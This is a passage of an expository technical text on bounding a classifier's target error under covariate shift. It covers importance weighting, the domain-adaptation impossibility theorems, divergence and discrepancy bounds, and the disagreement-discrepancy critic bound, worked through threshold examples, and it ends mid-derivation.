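# Error bounds under covariate shift built from disagreement between classifiers, and how adversarial shifts break them

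## Why a bound on target error needs an assumption

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. Engineers train it on labelled examples, then often use it on somewhat different inputs. For example, they may train a spam filter on one person's mail and use it on another's, or train a part-of-speech tagger on a few genres of documents and use it on others. Inputs from the new domain are plentiful but unlabelled, so engineers cannot count the classifier's mistakes there.

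One family of methods still tries to bound the number of mistakes. These methods train other classifiers to agree with the original on the old inputs, then measure how much they can disagree with it on the new ones. If a thorough search finds little disagreement, the original classifier probably still works. The resulting numerical bound on error depends on an assumption about the correct labels in the new domain. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as a very small example shows.

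### Definitions

The notation here is that of Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, who derived such a bound for deep neural networks. The source $S$ is the distribution that supplied the model's labelled training data. The target $T$ is the distribution the model meets in deployment, and it supplies only unlabelled inputs. Both are distributions over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. Covariate shift means that the inputs change and the labelling does not:

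$$S(x) \neq T(x), \qquad S(y \mid x) = T(y \mid x) \text{ for every } x.$$

The labelling function $y^*$ gives every input its correct label, $y^*(x) = y$. Under covariate shift, the same $y^*$ applies to both the source and target domains. It is also defined on inputs that never occur in the source domain, and most of the difficulty in bounding target error comes from those inputs.

For two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ and a distribution $D$, the disagreement is the share of inputs on which they predict different labels, and the zero-one error of $h$ is its disagreement with the labelling function:

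$$\epsilon_D(h, h') = \Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq h'(x)], \qquad \epsilon_D(h) = \epsilon_D(h, y^*).$$

A hypothesis class $H$ is the set of classifiers that a method searches or that its claim covers. A simple example is the set of thresholds on the real line, $H = \{h_t\}$, where $h_t(x) = 1$ if $x \geq t$ and $0$ otherwise.

Error is thus a special case of disagreement. We can estimate how often two known classifiers disagree on the target by running both on target inputs and counting how often their outputs differ. With 10,000 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from its mean) puts the measured fraction within about 1.4 percentage points of the true disagreement rate with 95% confidence. We can't estimate $\epsilon_T(h)$ this way because the second classifier would have to be $y^*$, which we can't run.

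An upper bound on the target error $\epsilon_T(h)$ is a number $U$, computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, such that $\epsilon_T(h) \leq U$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the samples, where the user chooses a small $\delta$. An estimate is meant to be close to $\epsilon_T(h)$ but can fall on either side of it. Suppose a model has error 0.10 after one shift and 0.50 after another. A method that returns 0.30 both times is exactly right on average, but after the second shift it leads the user to deploy a model that is wrong on half its inputs while the user believes it is wrong on fewer than a third. Rosenfeld and Garg found that earlier estimators did well on average across a wide range of image benchmarks, but overestimated accuracy by more as the true error grew.

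A bound is valid if the true error does not exceed it, and vacuous if it is too high to be informative. The bound $U = 1$ is always valid but vacuous, so the difficulty is finding one that is both valid and informative.

### Two labellings that fit the same data

Let the source inputs be uniform on $[0,1]$ and the target inputs uniform on $[2,3]$. The model $h$ predicts 1 when $x \geq 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. It makes no mistakes on the source, and it predicts 1 everywhere on the target.

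Two labelling functions fit this description. The function $g_1$ equals $h$ on the whole line, so it labels all of $[2,3]$ as 1. The function $g_0$ equals $h$ on $[0,1]$ and labels all of $[2,3]$ as 0. Covariate shift holds under either, because each is one fixed rule for both domains. Yet

$$\epsilon_T(h) = 0 \text{ if } y^* = g_1, \qquad \epsilon_T(h) = 1 \text{ if } y^* = g_0.$$

The available data are labelled source inputs and unlabelled target inputs. The source labels are the same under $g_1$ and $g_0$, so the data have the same distribution in both cases. Any procedure, randomised or not, therefore produces its outputs with the same probabilities in both, however much data it receives. A bound that is valid with probability $1 - \delta$ under $g_0$ must equal 1 with probability $1 - \delta$, so it equals 1 just as often under $g_1$, where the model is perfect. Any target error $p$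 between 0 and 1 is also possible, because a labelling that agrees with $h$ on the source and gives the label 0 to a fraction $p$ of $[2,3]$ makes the target error $p$.

An assumption about $y^*$ can exclude labelings that fit the source data. If $y^*$ must be a threshold $h_t$, then with enough source data only $t = 0.5$ remains possible, so $g_0$ is excluded and the target error is 0. If $y^*$ may also be an interval, with label 1 inside it and 0 outside, then $g_0$ is possible again (take the interval from 0.5 to 1.5) and the bound returns to 1. Both classes fit the source data equally well, so the choice between them has to come from outside the data, and we can be only as confident in the bound as we are in that choice.

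Rosenfeld and Garg remark that no one can bound error under distribution shift without assumptions. They add that this applies even to estimators that have done well in experiments. Anyone who relies on such an estimator assumes that the unstated condition behind its past success will also hold for the next shift.

### When the source covers the target

The example is extreme in one respect, since the two domains share no inputs at all. Where the source does produce every kind of input found in the target, covariate shift is enough in principle. The standard tool is importance weighting. Write $p(x)$ for the density of source inputs, $q(x)$ for that of target inputs, and $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$ for the density ratio. Then

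$$\epsilon_T(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\big[\, w(x)\, \mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y^*(x)\} \,\big].$$

The right-hand side involves only source inputs, whose labels are known. We count the mistakes on the source and weight each by $w(x)$ to correct for the input being rarer or more common in the target than in the source.

In a simple example, inputs fall into two regions, A and B, and within each region the source and target inputs have the same distribution. Region A holds 90% of the source and 50% of the target; region B holds 10% of the source and 50% of the target. The model errs on 2% of A and 30% of B, so its source error is $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$. The weights are $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ for A and $0.5/0.1 = 5$ for B. The weighted error is $0.56 \times 0.018 + 5 \times 0.030 = 0.16$, which equals the true target error and requires no target labels to compute.

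A cruder version needs only the worst-case ratio. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, defined the weight ratio $C$ as the smallest ratio of source probability to target probability, and noted that $\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h)/C$ for every classifier. In the two-region example, $C = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2$, so the bound is $0.048/0.2 = 0.24$, not far above the target error of 0.16. He also pointed out that the bound is weak when the source error cannot fall below some floor, because dividing that error by a small $C$ soon gives a number above 1.

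If region B instead holds only 0.1% of the source and still half of the target, the identity remains true, but the weight for B is now 500. A sample of 1,000 labelled source inputs contains one input from B on average. With probability 37% it contains none, and the weighted error is then near 0.01. If it contains exactly one, the weighted error is about 0.01 when the model classifies that input correctly and about 0.51 when it does not. The true value is still about 0.16. The standard error of the weighted count has risen to 0.27, from 0.027 when the weights were at most 5.

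Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), pointed out simple cases where importance weighting fails and asked which property of the weights determines whether it works. They proved upper and lower bounds for bounded weights. For unbounded weights, they gave guarantees that hold when the second moment $\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)^2]$ is finite. This moment is related to the Rényi divergence between the two distributions, and in the two-region example it is about 2.8 before the change and about 250 after it.

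Unbounded ratios are not rare. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) gives an example in which the source distribution is Gamma(1,1) and the target is Gamma(2,1), so $w(x) = x$. This ratio grows without limit, but its second moment under the source is only 2, so the condition of Cortes and colleagues holds. For regression and for a class of generative models, Xu and colleagues showed that if the source puts little enough probability where the ratio is large, a model fitted to the source alone keeps its error under control on the target, without reweighting. They too require every target input to lie within the range of the source.

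In practice the ratio is unknown and has to be estimated from samples. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) shows how to estimate the target average of any bounded function, such as a classifier's error indicator. The method estimates both densities, discards source samples whose estimated ratio exceeds a cut-off $B$, and averages the rest. If target inputs with a ratio above $B/4$ have total probability at most $\varepsilon$, and both density estimates are accurate enough, then on the order of $B^2/\varepsilon^2$ labelled source samples are enough to estimate the target average to within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$. However, densities are hard to estimate accurately for images or text, and the result gives no useful guarantee when a sizeable part of the target distribution lies where the source has very little probability.

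When the source and target don't overlap, the task is impossible even for someone who knows both densities exactly, as Adil and Błasiok note. The method then fails without warning. In the threshold example, the target density is zero on $[0,1]$, so every source input gets weight 0, and the weighted error is 0 whether $y^*$ is $g_1$ or $g_0$.

### The impossibility theorems

Overlap is one way out, and closeness might seem to be another: perhaps the trouble in the threshold example is only that $[2,3]$ lies so far from $[0,1]$. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, closed off that hope, at least for learning algorithms that receive labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. They examined three assumptions for a binary task:

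- the source and target inputs are close, by a distance built from the disagreement of pairs of classifiers in $H$;
- some single classifier in $H$ does well on both domains, meaning that $\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h)]$ is small;
- covariate shift holds.

Earlier work had shown that closeness and a small $\lambda$ together suffice. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. One theorem assumes covariate shift and a small $\lambda$, the other assumes covariate shift and close inputs, and both reach the same conclusion. For any tolerance, there are a labelled source and a set of target inputs such that, for every algorithm and sample size, some labelling function meets the two assumptions but, with probability at least 1/2, leaves the algorithm with target error of at least 1/2, which is no better than random guessing.

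The conditions on $H$ are mild. The theorem on small $\lambda$ requires that, on some part of the input space, the sets that classifiers in $H$ label 1 form a chain of more than two sets, each inside the next. Thresholds satisfy this. The theorem on close inputs requires that the VC dimension of $H$ (the largest number of points that $H$ can label in every possible way) be much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

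For the case where the source and target inputs are close, the proof places the source on the odd multiples of a tiny step and the target on the even multiples, and labels every source point 0. Any interval contains nearly equal shares of the two distributions, so threshold classifiers can barely distinguish them. One possible labelling function labels every target point 1 and another labels them all 0, and both agree with every source label. For any classifier the algorithm returns, the target errors under these two functions sum to 1, so at least one of the errors is 1/2 or more.

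The proof for small $\lambda$ interleaves points in the same way, and also shows a weakness of reweighting. Let the source cover $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere, and let the target lie in $[0.95, 1]$ on points that the source skips. Threshold classifiers here predict 1 below $t$ and 0 above it, the reverse of before. If the target labels are all 1, always predicting 1 gives source error 0.10 and target error 0. If they are all 0, the threshold at 0.85 gives source error 0.05 and target error 0. So $\lambda$ is at most 0.10 either way. An algorithm that minimises source error picks the threshold at 0.85 and predicts 0 on the target. One that first reweights the source to resemble the target concentrates on nearby points with label 1 and predicts 1. The data are the same under both target labellings, so each algorithm is right on every target point under one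 labelling and wrong on every target point under the other.

These theorems are about learning, but the construction also applies to evaluating an existing model. If a classifier has target error $e$ under one of the two candidate labellings, it has error $1 - e$ under the other, so a bound valid for both must be at least 1/2.

The constructions do rely on target points to which the source gives no probability. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a very small source weight on such points would not change the phenomenon, and the region with weight 500 is a reminder of why: a sample of realistic size would hardly ever include them. Ample overlap, however, does not make learning easy either. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, granted the learner covariate shift and, on top of it, a known class of small VC dimension that contains a perfect classifier for the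 target. As Ben-David states the result, for every finite input space $X$ there is such a class, of VC dimension 1, for which no algorithm can reach error $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$ (where $\varepsilon + \delta < 1/2$) on all tasks with a weight ratio of at least 1/2, if its source and target samples together number fewer than

$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\varepsilon + \delta))\,|X|}.$$

For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, $|X| = 2^{784}$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the formula requires more than $10^{117}$ samples.

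This theorem still allows a bound on a given model's target error. With a weight ratio of at least 1/2, the target error of any classifier is at most twice its source error, and a few thousand labelled source inputs are enough to measure the source error. The impossibly large sample is needed to find a good classifier when the small class fits the target but may not fit the source. The 2010 construction is a more serious obstacle to bounds, because it applies wherever the target contains inputs that the source practically never produces, and high-dimensional data contain many such inputs.

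These results are all worst cases, with the labelling function picked to defeat the algorithm. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, by Dong, Liu and Mao, replaces the worst case with a probability distribution over tasks. It proves that every learner's risk has a lower limit set by the uncertainty about the target labels that remains after seeing all the data. In the threshold example, if $g_1$ and $g_0$ are equally likely before seeing the data, they are equally likely afterwards, and no classifier has an expected target error below 1/2. A prior that favours $g_1$ would help, but that too is an assumption about labels.

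### Shifts chosen against the bound

A useful assumption therefore has to exclude labelling functions like $g_0$ without excluding the true one, $y^*$. Rosenfeld and Garg base their bound on the assumption that a classifier trained only to disagree with the model on the target disagrees with it there at least as much as $y^*$ does. This is plausible because, as they observe, nobody chose $y^*$ to make the model fail on the target, even though the model depends on $y^*$ through its training data.

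That argument is no longer convincing under an adversarial shift, in which a person or a training objective chooses something that works against the bound. An adversary who chooses the labels can pick a $y^*$ that contradicts the model on the target in a way that no classifier in the searched class can imitate. An adversary who chooses the representation, the internal features the classifiers use, can make source and target features look alike while their labels differ. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple counterexample showing that matched features and a small source error do not guarantee success on the target. An adversary who chooses the inputs can alter target examples so that the model misclassifies them and the classifiers that should expose the mistake also make it.

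## Bounds from the largest disagreement between two hypotheses

A natural way to bound the target error is to take the source error and add a measure of how far the inputs have moved. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, started from the variation distance, which looks for the set of inputs whose probability differs most between the two domains:

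$$d_1(S,T) = 2\sup_{B}\,\big|\Pr_S[B] - \Pr_T[B]\big|.$$

For binary tasks they proved that the target error is at most the source error, plus $d_1(S,T)$, plus a term for the difference between the two domains' labelling functions. Under covariate shift the last term is zero, and

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + d_1(S,T).$$

This bound holds even if an adversary picks $y^*$, because the inputs that $h$ gets wrong always form one of the sets $B$. But it is rarely useful, because finite samples from arbitrary distributions can't give an accurate estimate of $d_1$, and $d_1$ takes its largest value, 2, whenever the two domains share no inputs.

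Ben-David and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the domains only on sets of inputs where two classifiers from $H$ disagree. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate this distance. But the bound also gains a term that depends on the target labels, and an adversarial labelling can make that term large without changing the estimated distance.

### Deriving the bound

Disagreement obeys a triangle inequality. For any distribution $D$ and any three labellings $f_1, f_2, f_3$,

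$$\epsilon_D(f_1, f_2) \leq \epsilon_D(f_1, f_3) + \epsilon_D(f_3, f_2),$$

because wherever $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ, $f_3$ must differ from at least one of them.

The distance between the domains is the $H\Delta H$-divergence,

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h, h' \in H}\big|\epsilon_S(h,h') - \epsilon_T(h,h')\big|.$$

$H\Delta H$ is the collection of disagreement sets, one for each pair of classifiers in $H$. Half the divergence is the largest amount by which any pair's disagreement changes from one domain to the other, so it lies between 0 and 1.

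The derivation also uses $h^*$, the classifier in $H$ that attains the $\lambda$ from the impossibility theorems. We call $\lambda = \epsilon_S(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h^*)$ the joint error.

Now let $h$ be a model in $H$. On the target, the triangle inequality gives

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_T(h^*) + \epsilon_T(h, h^*).$$

Both $h$ and $h^*$ belong to $H$, so their disagreement changes by at most half the divergence when we move from the target to the source:

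$$\epsilon_T(h, h^*) \leq \epsilon_S(h, h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(S,T).$$

On the source, a second triangle inequality, this time through $y^*$, gives

$$\epsilon_S(h, h^*) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*).$$

Putting the three together and collecting the two errors of $h^*$ into $\lambda$, we get

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

No step uses covariate shift. If the labelling also changes between the domains, $\lambda$ absorbs the change.

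### What the samples can tell us

Labelled source data give an estimate of $\epsilon_S(h)$. The divergence compares classifiers in $H$ with each other and never mentions $y^*$, so unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate it. With $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension $d$, Ben-David and colleagues showed that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $h$ in $H$ at once,

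$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda,$$

where $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is the divergence measured on the samples.

The square-root term accounts for the error from using finite samples. For thresholds, which have VC dimension 1, it is about 0.19 with 10,000 inputs per domain and $\delta = 0.05$. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, which have VC dimension 1,601, it is about 7 with the same sample size, and reducing it to 0.1 requires nearly 100 million inputs per domain.

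Measuring $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is itself a classification problem. Each pair $h, h'$ defines a classifier that labels an input as target where the two disagree and as source elsewhere. It mislabels a share $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ of the source inputs and $1 - \epsilon_T(h,h')$ of the target inputs, so its two error rates add up to $1 - (\epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h'))$. The pair whose disagreement rises most from source to target therefore tells the domains apart best.

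Ben-David and colleagues tried a simplified version of this on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The target was apparel reviews, and the sources were reviews of other product types, such as books and DVDs. They trained a single linear classifier to separate source reviews from target reviews and turned its error into a distance. More distant sources led to higher target error, and the approximate bound had much the same shape as the true error curve as they varied the mix of source and target training data.

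However, the approximation did not give a guaranteed bound, because a bound needs an overestimate of the divergence and a single trained classifier can only underestimate it. They noted that computing an overestimate for linear classifiers is intractable. They also left out the sampling term, reasoning that their unlabelled samples were large, but the formula gives a value of about 9 for the 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews they had per domain. They said they had far too little data for meaningful numerical results and presented the experiment as an illustration of the theory.

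### The terms in the threshold example

In the threshold example, with the source on $[0,1]$ and the target on $[2,3]$, let $H$ be the set of increasing thresholds $h_t$, where the model is $h_{0.5}$. The thresholds $h_{1.5}$ and $h_{3.5}$ both predict 0 on the whole source. On the target, $h_{1.5}$ always predicts 1 and $h_{3.5}$ always predicts 0. Their disagreement rises from 0 on the source to 1 on the target, so half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous even if $\lambda = 0$.

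The joint error $\lambda$ depends on the true labelling. Under $g_1$, which labels the whole target 1, the model makes no errors in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$. Under $g_0$, which labels the whole target 0, the model gets every source input right and every target input wrong, so its two errors sum to 1. A threshold above 3 predicts 0 everywhere, which gets the whole target right and half the source wrong. Nothing in $H$ does better, so $\lambda = 0.5$. The full bound is therefore 1 under $g_1$, where the true error is 0, and 1.5 under $g_0$, where the true error is 1.

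### An adversarial labelling hides in the joint error

Computing $\lambda$ requires knowing the error of $h^*$ on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure this would not need to adapt a source classifier.

In fact $\lambda$ is almost as hard to learn as the target error itself. The bound can be rearranged to give a lower limit on $\lambda$. The model $h$ is one of the candidates for $h^*$, so its own two errors give an upper limit:

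$$\epsilon_T(h) - \epsilon_S(h) - \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) \;\leq\; \lambda \;\leq\; \epsilon_T(h) + \epsilon_S(h).$$

If the source error is 0.02 and half the divergence is 0.05, then $\lambda$ lies between $\epsilon_T(h) - 0.07$ and $\epsilon_T(h) + 0.02$. The bound could be informative only when the two measurable terms are small, and in that case $\lambda$ is nearly equal to the target error we set out to bound.

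An adversary who picks the labels of target inputs that the source never produces can change $\lambda$, but not the source error or the divergence. Suppose, as in the construction behind the impossibility theorems, that 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points alternate on a fine grid. Every source point is labeled 0, and the model predicts 0 everywhere. Thresholds can barely separate the two domains, so half the divergence is only 0.001. If every target label is also 0, the model is perfect and $\lambda = 0$. If the adversary instead labels every target point 1, the model is always wrong on the target. Any threshold that lowers the error on one domain then raises it on the other by about as much, and $\lambda = 0.999$. The source error, half the divergence and $\lambda$ add up to $0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1$, which is the true target error.

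The first two terms alone, without $\lambda$, would give 0.001 in both cases. Leaving out $\lambda$ amounts to assuming that some classifier in $H$ has low error in both domains, but an adversary who chooses the labels will make sure that none does.

Ben-David and colleagues left it out for the product reviews, reasoning that a single good sentiment classifier probably exists for all products, since words of praise and complaint keep their meaning from books to kitchenware. That assumption is sensible for reviews by ordinary customers but much weaker for a spam filter. Spammers can write messages in the vocabulary of legitimate mail, and then no simple classifier based on word counts may work on both the old mail and the new.

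### The discrepancy distance

The $H\Delta H$-divergence counts disagreements, so it applies only to classification. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replaced the count with an arbitrary loss function $L$, which makes the theory usable for regression as well. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T) = \max_{h,h' \in H}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[L(h(x),h'(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[L(h(x),h'(x))\big]\Big|.$$

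For the zero-one loss, the discrepancy distance equals half the $H\Delta H$-divergence. It is not a true distance, since it can be zero for two different distributions if no pair of classifiers in $H$ distinguishes them. Mansour and colleagues also replaced the VC dimension in the sampling term with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in $H$ can fit random labels on the sample. Because Rademacher complexity depends on the data, it can give a smaller sampling term.

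Their bound takes a different route through the triangle inequality. Let $h_S^*$ be the best classifier in $H$ on the source and $h_T^*$ the best on the target. Start on the target and go from $y^*$ to $h_T^*$. Then cross to the source at the cost of the discrepancy, and go from $h_T^*$ to $h$ by way of $h_S^*$. For the zero-one loss the result is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_T(h_T^*) + \epsilon_S(h, h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}(S,T) + \epsilon_S(h_S^*, h_T^*).$$

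The difference matters when even the best classifier makes mistakes. In the extreme case, $H$ contains only one classifier, with error 0.10 in both domains. The discrepancy is then 0, and Mansour and colleagues' bound gives 0.10, which is exact. The bound with $\lambda$ gives 0.30 because it counts the same mistakes three times, once in the source error and twice in $\lambda$. Neither bound is always smaller.

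The new form is no better against an adversary, because two of its terms, $\epsilon_T(h_T^*)$ and $\epsilon_S(h_S^*, h_T^*)$, still depend on the target labels. In the grid example with all target labels equal to 1, the best source classifier predicts 0 everywhere and the best target classifier predicts 1 everywhere, so $\epsilon_S(h_S^*, h_T^*)$ is 1 while everything we can measure is close to 0.

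Mansour and colleagues also asked whether reweighting the source points could reduce the discrepancy. On the real line it can, and a fast algorithm finds the best weights by making each source point's weight proportional to the number of target points between it and the next source point. But if some disagreement set contains target points and no source points, the discrepancy is at least the fraction of target points in that set, whatever the weights. In the threshold example, the algorithm puts all the weight on the source point nearest to 1, and the discrepancy stays at 1.

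### Searching over pairs, and fixing one of the two

Computing either distance requires a search over all pairs of classifiers in $H$. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, Mansour and colleagues give a method that lists every way of labelling $n$ sample points in time of order $n^{2d}$. With 10,000 points and 1,600 features, this is about $10^{12{,}800}$ steps. Practical methods search with gradients instead and may miss the pair that gives the largest value. The reported divergence is then too low, and the bound may be invalid.

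Even a perfect search gives a loose bound. Rosenfeld and Garg attribute this to the bound covering every classifier in $H$ at once, when the user wants to know about a single model. In the threshold example, the worst pair was $h_{1.5}$ and $h_{3.5}$. Neither is the model, and neither could be the true labelling because each mislabels half of the source.

The derivation never needed all pairs. It used the divergence only once, for the pair $h$ and $h^*$, and $h$ is the model we already have. It also needed only the rise in disagreement from source to target, so the absolute value can go too:

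$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \sup_{h' \in H}\big[\epsilon_T(h,h') - \epsilon_S(h,h')\big] + \lambda.$$

The term in brackets is the disagreement discrepancy between $h$ and $h'$, which is the basis of the bound with a trained critic. In the threshold example, a classifier with a threshold above 3 again maximizes this discrepancy with $h_{0.5}$. It disagrees with $h_{0.5}$ on the whole target, but also on half the source, so the supremum drops from 1 to 0.5.

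| Search | True labelling | Largest change in disagreement | $\lambda$ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | $g_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All pairs | $g_0$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| One classifier fixed to the model | $g_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One classifier fixed to the model | $g_0$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With the model fixed, the bound is informative under $g_1$ and exact under $g_0$, but $\lambda$ now matters more. Without $\lambda$, the bound would be 0.5 under both labellings, which is half the true error under $g_0$. This problem didn't show up in the looser search because the divergence term alone was already 1.

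Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, built their margin disparity discrepancy on this idea of fixing one classifier. They extended the theory to any number of classes and replaced the zero-one loss with a margin loss, which also penalises a classifier when the right class outscores the others by too little. They mainly wanted to train better classifiers. Gradient methods can handle maximising over one auxiliary classifier, so the theory leads to a minimax procedure in which the auxiliary classifier is trained to increase the discrepancy and the rest of the network is trained to reduce it. The resulting algorithm reached what was then state-of-the-art accuracy on difficult adaptation benchmarks. This is evidence that the discrepancy is useful for training, but it is little evidence about whether the discrepancy would give a valid bound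 for any particular shift.

Local discrepancies narrow the search further by taking the maximum over only part of $H$. But *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) observes that its local discrepancies cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation, so bounds built on them would not help an algorithm there.

### Measuring the change in labels directly

Recent work tries to replace $\lambda$ with something measurable. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) separate the effect of covariate shift from that of concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. The 2026 paper compares nine earlier bounds, published between 2006 and 2025. Seven contain $\lambda$, and the other two replace it with the average difference between the source and target labelling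 functions, $f_S$ and $f_T$. Chen and Xia rate none of the nine as estimable.

They object that the average difference may have no definite value. If the target contains inputs that the source never produces, the source distribution does not determine $f_S$ there, and the average can take almost any value. They conclude that such bounds are loose. The grid example shows that the bound can also be too low. Under covariate shift we set $f_S = f_T = y^*$, so the difference is 0. The source error is also 0 and the divergence is close to 0, but the target error is 1 when all target labels are 1. The inequality requires the labelling function to belong to $H$, because the divergence controls only disagreements between members of $H$.

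Chen and Xia avoid the problem by comparing labels at neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible. To that cost they add a small entropy penalty, with weight $\beta > 0$, which ensures that there is only one best pairing. The covariate shift $S_{\mathrm{Cov}}$ is the cost of this pairing. The concept shift $S_{\mathrm{Cpt}}$ is the average distance between the label distributions at the two ends of a pair. Their bound is

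$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\mathrm{Cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\mathrm{Cpt}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an average loss. The constant $L_h$ limits how fast the model's output can change with its input, and $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ limit how fast the loss can change with the label and with the output. The bound requires no hypothesis class or joint error, and it covers regression and random labels. It assumes that the model and the loss are smooth (Lipschitz continuous). A classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is not smooth, so the bound applies to the scores behind a prediction and not to the zero-one error.

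To apply the bound to the threshold example, we replace the jump at 0.5 with a steep ramp from 0 at 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. The ramp has slope 5, and its average absolute error on the source is 0.05. Every source input lies to the left of every target input, so all pairings have the same average distance, 2. The concept shift is 0.5 under both $g_1$ and $g_0$, since half the source labels differ from the constant target label in either case. The bound is $0.05 + 5 \times 2 + 0.5 = 10.55$, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The concept shift is positive even though covariate shift holds exactly, because the paired inputs are 2 apart on average and straddle the point where the label changes.

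The bound can be much tighter on real data. In the 2026 paper, Chen and Xia trained a small network to predict the thermal stability of enzymes from 60 families and tested it on 120 others. Across the test families, the bound mostly lay just above the measured error, and the concept shift accounted for much of the bound. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was looser but still followed the test error during training. High-dimensional inputs make the plain estimate of the transport cost far too large, so Chen and Xia correct it by splitting each sample and subtracting the distance between its two halves. They prove that the corrected estimate converges for $\beta = 0$, but their guarantee for the concept shift requires $\beta > 0$.

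In the grid example, an adversary would again act through the concept shift. Neighbouring points are one tiny step apart, so the covariate shift is negligible at small $\beta$. If all the target labels are 1, the concept shift is 1, and the bound correctly equals the true error. But estimating the concept shift requires labelled target data, because the estimator compares source labels with target labels. Anyone who has such data can count the model's mistakes directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 labelled target inputs give the error rate to within about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever an adversary did to the labelling function beforehand. The transport bound is then more useful for diagnosis, as in the enzyme task, where it attributes the failure mainly to a change in how stability depends on the inputs.

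## The bound from one trained critic

Fixing one classifier of the pair to the model under evaluation tightened the divergence bound, but the bound still contained the joint error $\lambda$, which requires target labels to compute. Rosenfeld and Garg remove $\lambda$ by starting from an exact identity and making one assumption about the identity's only unknown quantity.

### An identity for the target error

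The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is their disagreement on the target minus their disagreement on the source:

$$\Delta(h, h') = \epsilon_T(h, h') - \epsilon_S(h, h').$$

Swapping the two classifiers does not change the value. It lies between $-1$ and $1$, and it is negative when the two classifiers agree more on the target than on the source.

Now put the labelling function $y^*$ in the place of $h'$. The two disagreements become the model's target error and source error, so

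$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

This step adds no slack, unlike the triangle inequalities behind the older bounds. In the two-region example, the source error was 0.048 and the target error was 0.16, so $\Delta(h, y^*)$ is 0.112.

The identity relies on covariate shift, because the same $y^*$ has to appear in both errors. If the labelling changes from $y^*_S$ to $y^*_T$, the same steps and one triangle inequality give

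$$\epsilon_T(h) \leq \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h, y^*_T) + \epsilon_S(y^*_S, y^*_T),$$

where the last term is the share of source inputs whose correct label is different under the target's rule. *ODD* (2025) gives a general version of Rosenfeld and Garg's bound that likewise has an extra term for a change of labelling. The extra term is zero under covariate shift, and the original bound then returns.

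### Putting a critic in the place of the labelling function

$\Delta(h, y^*)$ is the only term we cannot estimate, because it depends on the target labels. We can estimate $\Delta(h, h')$ from unlabelled inputs for any classifier $h'$ that we can run. If we find an $h'$ whose discrepancy with $h$ is at least as large as that of $y^*$, replacing $\Delta(h, y^*)$ with $\Delta(h, h')$ in the identity gives an upper bound.

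Rosenfeld and Garg call such an $h'$ a critic. We can think of it as a hypothetical labelling function: if the critic's labels were the correct ones, the model's accuracy would fall by $\Delta(h, h')$ between source and target. The critic assumption is that the real fall is no larger than the worst one we can find this way. In its ideal form, for a hypothesis class $H$, it is

$$\Delta(h, y^*) \leq \max_{h' \in H} \Delta(h, h'),$$

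and with the identity it gives

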